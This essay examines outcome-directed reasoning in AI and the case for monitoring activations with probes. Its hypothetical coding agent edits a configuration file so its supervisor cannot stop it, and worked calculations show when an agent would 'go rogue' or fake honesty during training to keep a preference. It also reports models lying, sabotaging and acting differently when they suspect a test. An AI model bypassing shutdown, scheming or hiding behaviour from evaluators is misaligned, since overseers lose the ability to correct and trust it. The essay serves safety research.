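# Why Detecting Outcome-Directed Reasoning Inside AI Systems Matters for Safety Monitoring

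## Deciding by outcomes and deciding by rules

Outcome-directed reasoning means choosing an action based on a forecast of its results and a preference among the possible results. AI safety researchers often call it consequentialist cognition. They contrast it with following a learned rule or habit, in which a feature of the situation triggers a response without any forecast. Many believe the most serious dangers from advanced AI, such as a system that hides its aims or resists shutdown, depend on outcome-directed reasoning. If they are right, a tool that could detect this reasoning inside a working system would be valuable for safety.

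The usual starting point is Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In this entry, a system reasons from consequences when it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. A summary of the entry on Arbital lists four requirements: predicting the outcomes of different actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions that lead to high-ranking ones, and outputting those actions. For example, a traveller goes to the airport today to be in Oxford tomorrow, not because they like airports. A chess program that searches many moves ahead reasons the same way, but only about the game. People can link consequences across domains, as when a player makes a good chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car to fetch the milk.

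Decision theory has a compact way to write this down. Let a be an action the system could take and s a possible outcome. P(s | a) is the probability the system gives to s if it does a, and U(s), the utility, is a number for how much it values s. An outcome-directed system chooses the action a that maximises

Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s),

which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each of them.

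The values have to be numbers because a ranking alone can't always settle choices between uncertain outcomes. If we know only that someone prefers full success to partial success, and partial success to failure, we can't tell whether they would swap a certain partial success for a coin toss between the other two. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem, which says that if preferences over gambles satisfy four conditions (any two gambles are comparable, there are no cycles, small changes in probability cause no sudden reversals, and mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which is preferred), then some U exists whose probability-weighted average reproduces those preferences exactly. The theorem covers only the pattern of preferences, so it leaves open what goes on inside whoever has them.

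*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the formula with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse values cheese at 1 and no cheese at 0. Going right is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left is worth 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse knows this, going left is worth 0.70 and the mouse goes left instead.

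A mouse with a fixed habit of turning right looks just as clever until the cheese moves, after which it keeps turning right and eats three times in ten. Its choice has the form "given this cue, do that", which includes neither P nor U. A rule-like disposition is a tendency to respond to features of a situation or an action in a set way, without weighing what will follow. Such a disposition need not be crude. It can result from long training, and it can respond to the act itself, as when a clerk will not backdate a form whatever the reason offered.

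Psychologists made much the same distinction in animals and people long before anyone applied it to software. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* counts behaviour as goal-directed when it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the subject wants that outcome at the moment of choice. Habits don't meet the second criterion. *Motivational control of habits* explains that an established habit no longer responds to changes in the value of its reward, which is why experimenters change that value and watch whether the action changes too. The same literature calls goal-directed control "model-based" because it uses an internal model linking actions to future states, and habitual control "model-free" because it retrieves stored values for actions without using such a model.

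Some systems behave as if they chose by outcomes, although they do no forecasting. Yudkowsky calls this pseudoconsequentialism, and his main example is natural selection. Spiders can fairly be said to weave webs because webs catch prey, but nothing ever predicted that the webs would catch it. Spiders whose webs worked left more descendants, and over millions of years the result came to resemble design. His other example is a program that has learned the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, or training on reward. The program may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may only repeat moves that won before. As long as the game stays the same, an observer can predict the program correctly by assuming that it moves the paddle in order to win. The difference between such a system and one that forecasts appears when the environment changes, as when people took up birth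 control and human genes did not adjust.

The Pong player therefore follows something like rules, which past outcomes selected. It does not forecast future outcomes when it moves. The same is true of a thermostat. Levine points out that if someone wires a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater, it will cool the room more as the room gets colder. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. They treat most trained game-playing programs the same way. Once training ends and the program's parameters stop changing, it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, though the training process would have adapted.

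Fixed parameters do not rule out forecasting, however, because training may have built a program that looks ahead each time it runs, as a chess engine does. A language model trained only to reproduce the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), but developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and win human approval. It is hard to tell from the training method alone how much of the resulting behaviour comes from looking ahead and how much from learned habit.

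A single system can also use both kinds of decision-making. The dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a spectrum from replaying a memorised plan to working out every action on the spot, backwards from the desired result. One participant adds that a system can sit at different points for different tasks: it might choose chess moves by explicit search and tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. It might also understand how to seize more computing power without ever using that knowledge in its planning. It is therefore more useful to ask how a system made a particular decision than whether the whole system "is a consequentialist", which will often have no clear answer.

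The term "consequentialist cognition" describes how a decision was made and implies neither approval nor blame. It can be confused with consequentialism in ethics, which LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines as the theory that people should choose their actions by the outcomes they expect. A burglar who watches a house for a week before breaking in is reasoning from consequences, whatever his ethical views. Even a utilitarian doesn't always reason this way, for example when holding a door open out of habit.

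### An overnight job

Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to get a project's test suite to pass by morning. The agent can edit files and start and stop processes. Around midnight, with the tests still failing, it reads in a configuration file that a supervising process will stop its job at one o'clock.

Developers already face similar situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed and paused access.

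Suppose first that training has given an agent a rule-like disposition to report any operator's limit that gets in the way of a task, and then stop. The agent meets such a limit, so it writes a note on the state of the tests and lets the job end. If asked, it may well be able to explain that stopping the job means failing tests in the morning, but that knowledge doesn't affect its decision.

An outcome-directed agent chooses between actions by comparing their forecast outcomes. Suppose it values a passing test suite at 1 and anything else at 0. If it reports and stops, there is perhaps a 5 per cent chance that someone on the night shift restarts the job and the tests pass. If it edits the configuration so that the supervising process skips its job, the chance is 80 per cent. The expected values are 0.05 and 0.80, so the agent makes the edit. It bypasses supervision because a stopped job cannot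 pass the tests, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive or any hostility to supervision. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's formal model of much the same predicament and questions how much it proves about catastrophe. In the model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or act to make a press less likely. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably act to prevent the press. The assumption that matters a great deal for the coding agent is that the agent cares only about what happens after it acts, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Without that assumption, the result need not follow. If the coding agent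 valued every outcome reached by tampering at −1, the edit would be worth −1, the report would still be worth 0.05, and the agent would report. Outcome-directed reasoning leads to the bad act here only when the agent's ranking of outcomes leaves out something the operators care about.

The first ranking changes if an engineer reviews every change to the configuration within minutes and the agent predicts that she would undo the edit and cancel the job for good. Tampering then gives a 1 per cent chance of a pass, against 5 per cent for reporting, so the outcome-directed agent writes its note and stops. The rule-following agent does the same, perhaps word for word. The two agents behave differently again on the night the engineer is on holiday. Levine gives a simpler case, from a game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end during training. "Move right" and "go to the coin" fit the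 training record equally well, and they lead to different behaviour only once someone moves the coin. Researchers disagree about how far well-chosen tests of behaviour can distinguish such cases, which is one reason for wanting to look inside the system.

### Activations, probes and false alarms

A neural network is a long calculation. Training sets its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once the network is in use. When the network processes an input, it computes more numbers layer by layer, called activations. These change with the input, so if the coding agent is weighing what will happen at one o'clock, one would expect to find some sign of it in the activations.

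A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. The most common kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". If a weighted sum of the activations at the last word exceeds the threshold exactly when the subject is plural, the sum is a probe for grammatical number. To build such a probe for the coding agent, researchers would collect activations from runs in which it was reasoning about the effects of a stop and runs in which it was not, then fit the weights that best separate the two sets. An activation monitor runs probes or similar readers while the model works and flags cases for review.

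A probe can succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies the property of interest. Levine notes that to show the network uses what the probe reads, researchers have to overwrite that part of the activations with its value from a different input and see whether the behaviour changes.

Monitors also flag some harmless cases, and the share of harmless cases they flag is called the false positive rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, a company that runs 20,000 harmless jobs a night will get 200 false flags. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces that number, but the monitor then misses more of the cases it should catch.

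### The argument for monitoring

The case for watching an AI system's internal reasoning in this way rests on three premises.

1. Outcome-directed reasoning drives the worst risks from advanced AI, above all power-seeking and scheming.
2. Outcome-directed reasoning leaves a readable trace in a system's activations.
3. A monitor can read that trace in time for someone to prevent the harm.

If all of them hold, developers have good reason to build such monitors and to act on their warnings. This argument fails if any one of them does not hold, though the monitors might still have some narrower use.

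Arbital traces risky strategies, such as resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers, to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domain. The same entry allows that pseudoconsequentialism may be enough. For example, a coding agent might disable supervisors because training had rewarded doing so, without forecasting the result at the time. A monitor that looks for forecasting would not detect this.

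The hope for a readable trace has an informal version and a mathematical one. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggested that a model acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception, in which case its activations could expose it even when its outputs do not. On the mathematical side, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that competence at multi-step goals requires a predictive model of the environment. Take an agent that can pursue chains of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate that falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. By offering it either-or goals and noting which it pursues, one can recover the probability P of any transition in its environment to within

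√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an even-odds transition and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51, and about 0.05 when n is 201. Such recovery is provably impossible for agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. The recovery theorem is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find forecasts inside capable agents, but a monitor needs more. The theorem shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices, but not where the model is in the activations or whether the agent uses it when deciding.

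Timing matters because some acts remove the chance to correct them. *Anomalous Concept Detection for Detecting Hidden Cognition* argues for interrupting hidden reasoning before it leads to outcomes that are hard to detect or that make later monitoring harder, such as a system removing its own off-switch. The coding agent's edit is one such act. It takes a fraction of a second, and afterwards the process that would have stopped the job no longer applies to it. A flag raised at 12:04 a.m. is useful if the edit comes at 12:10 and something can hold the job in between. If the engineer first sees the flag in the morning report, it is useful only for learning what went wrong.

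## How reasoning from outcomes leads to power-seeking

The coding agent that edits its configuration file gains only a few more hours of running time, which its operators did not mean it to have. This is still power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from correction in ways the developers did not intend. Many safety researchers worry that a more capable system with wider access would reason the same way and decide that much larger gains were worth taking.

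The argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that harmless goals do not guarantee a harmless system. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone unplugs it, so it ranks any action that allows this very low and will try to prevent it. Extra computing power and energy would help it play, so it will try to get them, and its ranking gives it no reason to consider whom it takes them from. It will also try to protect the ranking itself from changes. Similarly, an agent that loves books might end up burning them if it let someone rewrite its goals, which is a terrible outcome by its present goals.

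The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals are so widely useful. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

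Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to seek resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep recounting them to be more certain, and it would have some use for more resources to do so as long as it had nothing better to do. He also allows for exceptions, since an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that wants others to trust its promises may have reason to change its goals.

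Reasoning from outcomes leads to power-seeking only if the agent can predict how events such as being shut down would affect its goal. An ordinary chess engine predicts only the game, so it doesn't resist being unplugged. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it also predicts that it couldn't play chess if someone unplugged it.

### When going rogue is worth it

An agent will not necessarily seek power just because power would help it achieve a goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI in 2021, now thinks he described instrumental convergence too vaguely in some of his earlier work. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), he explains what other conditions must hold before an AI "goes rogue", his term for seeking power in problematic and unintended ways.

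Some of Carlsmith's conditions concern agency. The system must be able to search over plans and choose between them by some criterion, and that search must drive what it does. Carlsmith notes that a language model may write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting what will happen once someone reads them. The system must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, which people who resolve to go to the gym every day often fail to do. And it must consider a rogue option. An employee may never have thought of embezzling because she would reject the idea at once, or she may have overlooked a crime that would have profited her. Carlsmith would not want to rely on an AI overlooking a plan that it would have chosen, since safety would then depend on a very capable system continuing to make what is, by its own standards, a mistake.

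The system must also give at least a little weight to causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period, because power takes time to gain and more time to use. If the coding agent had to finish in ten minutes, it might not have time to break into other machines for extra computing power, however useful that would be. Editing one line of a file helps the agent within the same night, so small acts of power-seeking require a much shorter time horizon than large ones.

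Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions, at least in weak forms, and that developers will strengthen them because they want systems that can do a week-long coding project or run a company. He is less sure whether models have long time horizons or consider rogue options. Few companies want an AI that tries to make as much money as possible over all time, and many useful tasks are short. But a model can acquire a long horizon by accident, for example by learning a version of "harmlessness" that includes minimising harm in the distant future.

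The remaining question is whether going rogue is the better choice overall. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She might get away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal to get it, then live abroad under a different identity. She thinks the chance of failure is about even. Her alternative is to keep her current job. Her decision depends on the odds, how content she is with the job, how much she wants the money if she has to live that way, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she wants to avoid failure.

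To see how these fit together, take an AI agent with the following values, all of them invented. Complying is worth 60 to it. The power it would gain by going rogue is worth 100. It dislikes the steps it would have to take, which subtracts 30 if the attempt succeeds. A failed attempt is worth −50. Let p be the chance of success, and suppose that the agent simply averages over outcomes, which is stricter than anything Carlsmith assumes. Going rogue is then worth

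p × (100 − 30) + (1 − p) × (−50) = 120p − 50.

At a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected value of going rogue is 10, far below the 60 for complying, so the agent complies. At 90 per cent it is 58, and the agent still complies. At 99 per cent it is 68.8, and the agent goes rogue. The agent switches when its chance of success passes 110/120, or about 92 per cent, even though its motives stay the same.

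An operator who watched this agent for a year while its chances of success were 50 per cent would see no misconduct and learn very little about what it would do at 95 per cent. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It may cooperate with people while that yields the most decimals, but it would destroy them as soon as it expected that to yield more. An agent's chances can improve for ordinary reasons, such as when a developer releases a more capable version, an administrator grants wider permissions or a reviewer goes on holiday.

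This is a strong reason to monitor an agent's reasoning as well as its conduct. If the agent compares its options every night, including the nights when it behaves well, a monitor that could read the comparison could detect that the agent is considering the rogue option long before it switches to it. The monitor would have nothing to detect until the agent first considered that option.

The point at which the agent switches also moves when the other numbers change. If failure were worth 0 instead of −50, the agent would go rogue once its chance of success reached about 86 per cent. If it found a route it minded less, so that the steps subtracted 10 instead of 30, it would do so at about 79 per cent. If complying were worth 70, even certain success would not make going rogue the better choice. Carlsmith calls shaping an agent's values "motivation control" and shaping its circumstances "option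 control". He expects safety to need some of each, just as people prevent robbery both by making it difficult and by teaching their children that it is wrong. A monitor whose warnings lead someone to intervene is a form of option control, since it lowers the agent's chance of success.

Much of the older literature could skip a detailed analysis of an AI's options and motives because it assumed a superintelligence able to take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system would face little risk of failure, and if it disliked one route it could look for another. Omohundro suggests, for example, that a system averse to changing its own code might build a second program to do the modified computations. With so many easy routes, even a slight benefit from power would be enough reason to seek it. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would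 have this kind of advantage, but not obvious, partly because somewhat weaker AIs would already be there to help contain it. Without that advantage, he thinks, predicting that a system will seek power requires examining its options and motives in detail.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing. The best-known attempt is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, each state pays a reward, and what comes next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state s as

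Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in s, V*(s) is the total discounted reward from s onwards for an agent that acts as well as possible, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals. The factor in front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

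The paper's main example is a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, where the agent stays forever, and the other two lead to a left room and a right room, with slightly more freedom of movement in the right. If the agent cares about its long-run average reward, it wants a good place to settle. It can stay put in four places: shutdown, one spot in the left room and two in the right. If we assign any list of different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown is the best of the four places in a quarter of the orderings, so the agent does best to avoid shutdown in at least three-quarters of them.

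Turner and colleagues had proved this for at least half the shuffles. Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice.

By the general theorem, if the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of those open to it in another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most reward functions. "Most" again means at least half the shuffles of any reward function.

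These proofs are correct, but they cover less than the titles suggest. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that every shuffle counts equally, with no training process to make some goals more likely than others. "Power" here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which a hospital or a charity also wants to be. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

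### Objections from philosophers

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In his view, an argument for catastrophe has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, and the leading arguments do not come close to showing this.

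Part of the usual evidence comes from simple systems that learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignored the chests they opened. Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will become catastrophic, because language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

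A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act, because the model can know the right answer without using it when it plans. Bostrom's paper also contains a reply in principle, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a system might understand human values well without sharing them. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones training tends to produce.

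Thorstad offers a counterexample to the theorems. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through forever but cannot leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal at least as often as entering either room. If this works, designers have an easy fix. But a sophisticated agent might see that these states are much alike and treat them as one, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

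Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems shuffle values among outcomes. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have had such values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make it more likely either. This objection seems to succeed against any attempt to read the theorems' fractions as probabilities, because an agent's values come from its training, which the theorems leave out.

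The case for monitoring can still hold despite all this, because it does not depend on the catastrophic claim. It requires only that, for some systems, getting around their operators will sometimes be worthwhile. Thorstad's comparison with people allows for that, since he admits that he sometimes compromises his own scruples.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by asking what a rational agent would choose if its desires were random. He gives each possible world a random value, independent of the others and spread evenly around the same average. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one brings power.

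Biases appear when there are more acts to choose from. An act whose result is certain has the value of the one world it leads to, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to any of 100 worlds with equal probability has their average value, which varies only a tenth as much. The best of several acts usually has an extreme value, so the agent tends to favour acts whose results are more certain. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards choices that leave more choices open later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself, and concludes that the biases he does find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

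One critic replied that most agents with random goals would still benefit from gaining control early and using it later. Gallow agreed that more plans begin by gaining power, which favours those plans as a group, but answered that a competing bias works against them. No single plan of this kind is more likely than its rival to be the better choice. A more serious problem is the assumption that each world's value is independent of the others. An agent that likes chess will probably like most worlds with a lot of chess, and more resources would help it reach any of them.

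Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Whether real models reason this way

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, raised a more practical objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. As he describes it, pessimists argue that training rewards a model for achieving many different goals in many environments. Because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, they expect the model to learn to seek power in general and eventually to seek it in the real world. Amodei thinks the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In particular, they assume that a model has a single narrow goal and pursues it "in a clean, consequentialist manner".

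According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that the reality is much messier, with models picking up a vast range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from the human writing they first train on. He believes later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out the method from the goal alone.

He still thinks models could be dangerous. He notes that AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated by hacking software environments, and he expects some of their strange behaviours to be persistent and destructive. A model might act like the rebellious AIs in science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. It might also seek power because its persona is power-hungry, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than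 anything a mastermind could accomplish. Carlsmith mentions a similar possibility, that a system which gained power because it was useful in training comes to value it for its own sake, as some people value money.

Like a pseudoconsequentialist agent, a model with a power-hungry persona might take an extra permission without forecasting the outcome, so a monitor would have no forecast to detect. The model would be easier to catch if its goal took several steps to reach, because it would then have to plan.

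*Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives a further reason to doubt that capable models will pursue the same outcomes in every context. An assistant might make sure that someone gets to a meeting next Thursday and, in another session, investigate a scientific question. It could plan competently both times even though its goals came from the prompt and none carried over between sessions. This is somewhat reassuring about long campaigns for power, but less so about small acts. The coding agent bypassed its supervisor even though its goal also came from its instructions and would have lapsed in the morning.

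A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that what Amodei calls a "hidden assumption" is a carefully argued conclusion. Suppose an agent values many things, each with diminishing returns up to some ceiling. As the agent gains resources, it gets close to the ceiling on most of them, and nearly everything it acquires then goes to whichever value is approaching its ceiling most slowly. An agent with complicated values can therefore behave, on a large enough scale, as if it had only one. This is plausible for an agent that has enormous resources and maximises a fixed sum of such values, but Amodei doubts that training produces agents of that kind.

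Other critics think it hardly matters how today's models work. They argue that reasoning from outcomes is so effective that a system that never seeks power will be too weak for the most ambitious tasks, and that if one company builds a powerful system that doesn't seek power, another can build a stronger one that does. Defenders of Amodei's position answer with the example of a programming agent much like the rule-following one on the overnight job. It might find no fault in an argument that taking over the world would help it finish the software, and still keep writing code because training shaped it to do that. People often behave this way too, although getting to the Moon required them to work backwards from the goal.

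## How reasoning from outcomes leads to scheming

An agent that expects an attempt to seize power to fail will comply until its chances improve. If it can also predict how its developers will react to its behaviour, it can use good behaviour to gain power, because developers release the models that pass their tests and give more access to the models they trust. Scheming means hiding misaligned aims from developers as part of a plan to pursue those aims, and a scheming model may show only good behaviour for long periods.

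Suppose training has accidentally given a coding model a lasting preference for as many programs as possible to use a software library it wrote. A user asks which library would suit a project, and a rival library is clearly better. The model infers that the conversation is part of its training. If it recommends its own library, it may gain one user, but graders will mark the answer down and training will adjust the model's weights, probably removing the preference. If it recommends the rival, the preference may survive until the model's release, when it will advise millions of people and nobody will grade most of its answers.

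Let one extra user now be worth 1 to the model, and reaching release with the preference intact be worth 100. Let h be the chance that the preference survives if the model answers honestly, and d the chance that it survives if the model promotes its own library. Honesty is the better choice when

100h > 1 + 100d.

If h is 0.7 and d is 0.1, honesty is worth 70 and promotion 11, so the model recommends the rival.

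The plan fails if any piece is missing. A model that cares only about the current conversation places no value on what happens after release. Promotion is then worth 1 and honesty 0, so the model promotes its library and training corrects it. A model that doesn't know it is in training, or can't predict what graders will dislike, has no reason to think h is larger than d, so it also reveals its preference. A model that answers from habit won't change its answer even if it understands all this. To scheme, a model has to forecast how graders will respond, how training will then change its preferences, and what it could achieve after release, and it has to act on those forecasts.

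A model with a plain disposition to give honest advice would also recommend the rival library, perhaps in the same words. Developers then learn nothing from behavioural tests about which model they have. If they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is scheming, and schemers and honest models both pass 99 tests in 100, the chance is still 10 per cent however many tests the model passes. This is the main reason researchers give for looking inside the model. A scheming model has to work out something about its graders that an honest model doesn't need to consider, and that extra reasoning might show in its activations.

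Behaviour can also change under test without any forecasting. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recalls how, in 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. His program tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, pause there, and replicate normally once released. As with the spiders' webs, selection alone produced the behaviour, so a monitor that looks for forecasts would miss its equivalent in a trained model. According to the same essay, Ofria finally succeeded by watching for the unwanted behaviour itself and shutting it down as it began.

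### Whether training would produce a schemer

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes schemers from models whose only goal is a high score in the current episode, the period over which training pushes a model to earn reward. A score-seeking model may flatter or mislead its graders, but it has no goals beyond the episode. Carlsmith thinks schemers are more dangerous because they would try hardest to keep people from discovering the problem, and they might also sabotage work on controlling later AI systems.

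His main argument for expecting schemers is that many different goals would lead a model to perform well in training. A model that does well because it directly wants what the graders reward needs a fairly specific goal. But a model could want almost anything in the long run, such as a popular software library or more decimals of pi, and still do well in training if it saw good performance as a way to get it. Training might produce such a goal by accident, since goals don't obviously come with a time limit. Or, once a model understands its situation, giving it a long-term goal might be the easiest way for training to raise its score.

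Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt this. Behaving well may not protect a model's goals, because training can keep changing them. In the library example, if the preference has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving whatever the model does, honesty is worth 10 and promotion 11, so scheming is no longer the better choice. The rewards of scheming might also be too distant or unlikely. If reaching release were worth 1 instead of 100, promotion would again be the better choice, at 1.1 to 0.7. And training changes a model in tiny steps, each of which has to improve its score, so it might not be able to turn an honest model into a schemer gradually. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but points out that people have had similar intuitions about why eyes couldn't evolve.

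Another reason for doubt is that scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work backwards from its long-term goal to see that a good score is useful, and keep checking for chances to escape or defect, while an honest model can get straight on with the task. If the extra reasoning makes a schemer slower or less accurate, training will favour models that do without it. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in writing that people can follow, and making real opportunities to escape hard to distinguish from traps. A schemer might have a simpler goal, but he guesses that this saves less effort than the extra reasoning takes, since every capable model needs concepts such as honesty and human values anyway.

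The reasoning that slows a schemer down is also what a monitor would look for. A very capable model may need very little of it, though, just as an experienced employee can tell in a moment that the boss would object to something.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and was trained on varied, long tasks with the standard methods of 2023. His estimate assumes that researchers have no strong tools for detecting scheming inside a model. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, reaches a much lower figure by considering the order in which the necessary properties develop. He argues that long-term goals and situational awareness are very unlikely to appear during a model's initial training, and that they are unlikely to develop in a dangerous order later. The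 order matters because a model whose goals already match its developers' by the time it understands training has no reason to deceive them. Today's models clearly understand a good deal about their situation, but there is much less evidence that they have long-term goals of their own.

### Covert actions and awareness of tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of how to train this kind of behaviour away. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models were not capable of full-blown scheming, so the researchers measured "covert actions" instead. These included lying, withholding information, and deliberately breaking rules or underperforming in tests.

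The researchers trained the models to reason explicitly about a written set of rules that banned covert actions and required the models to be open with people. They then ran 26 kinds of test in more than 180 environments, many of them very different from the training examples. Covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. In some of the remaining cases, a model quoted the rules correctly but broke them anyway, and in others it misquoted them to justify its actions.

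These figures are less encouraging because the models often wrote that they were probably in a test, and the training made such remarks more common. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor. The training suppressed the sabotage, but carefully chosen prompts brought it back.

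Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. By late 2026 it was routine. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, examined recent models in Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts.

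A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In Anthropic's own audits, which include readings of the model's internal activity, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

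A small experiment on the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) used a test environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and Peralice calls it very tentative.

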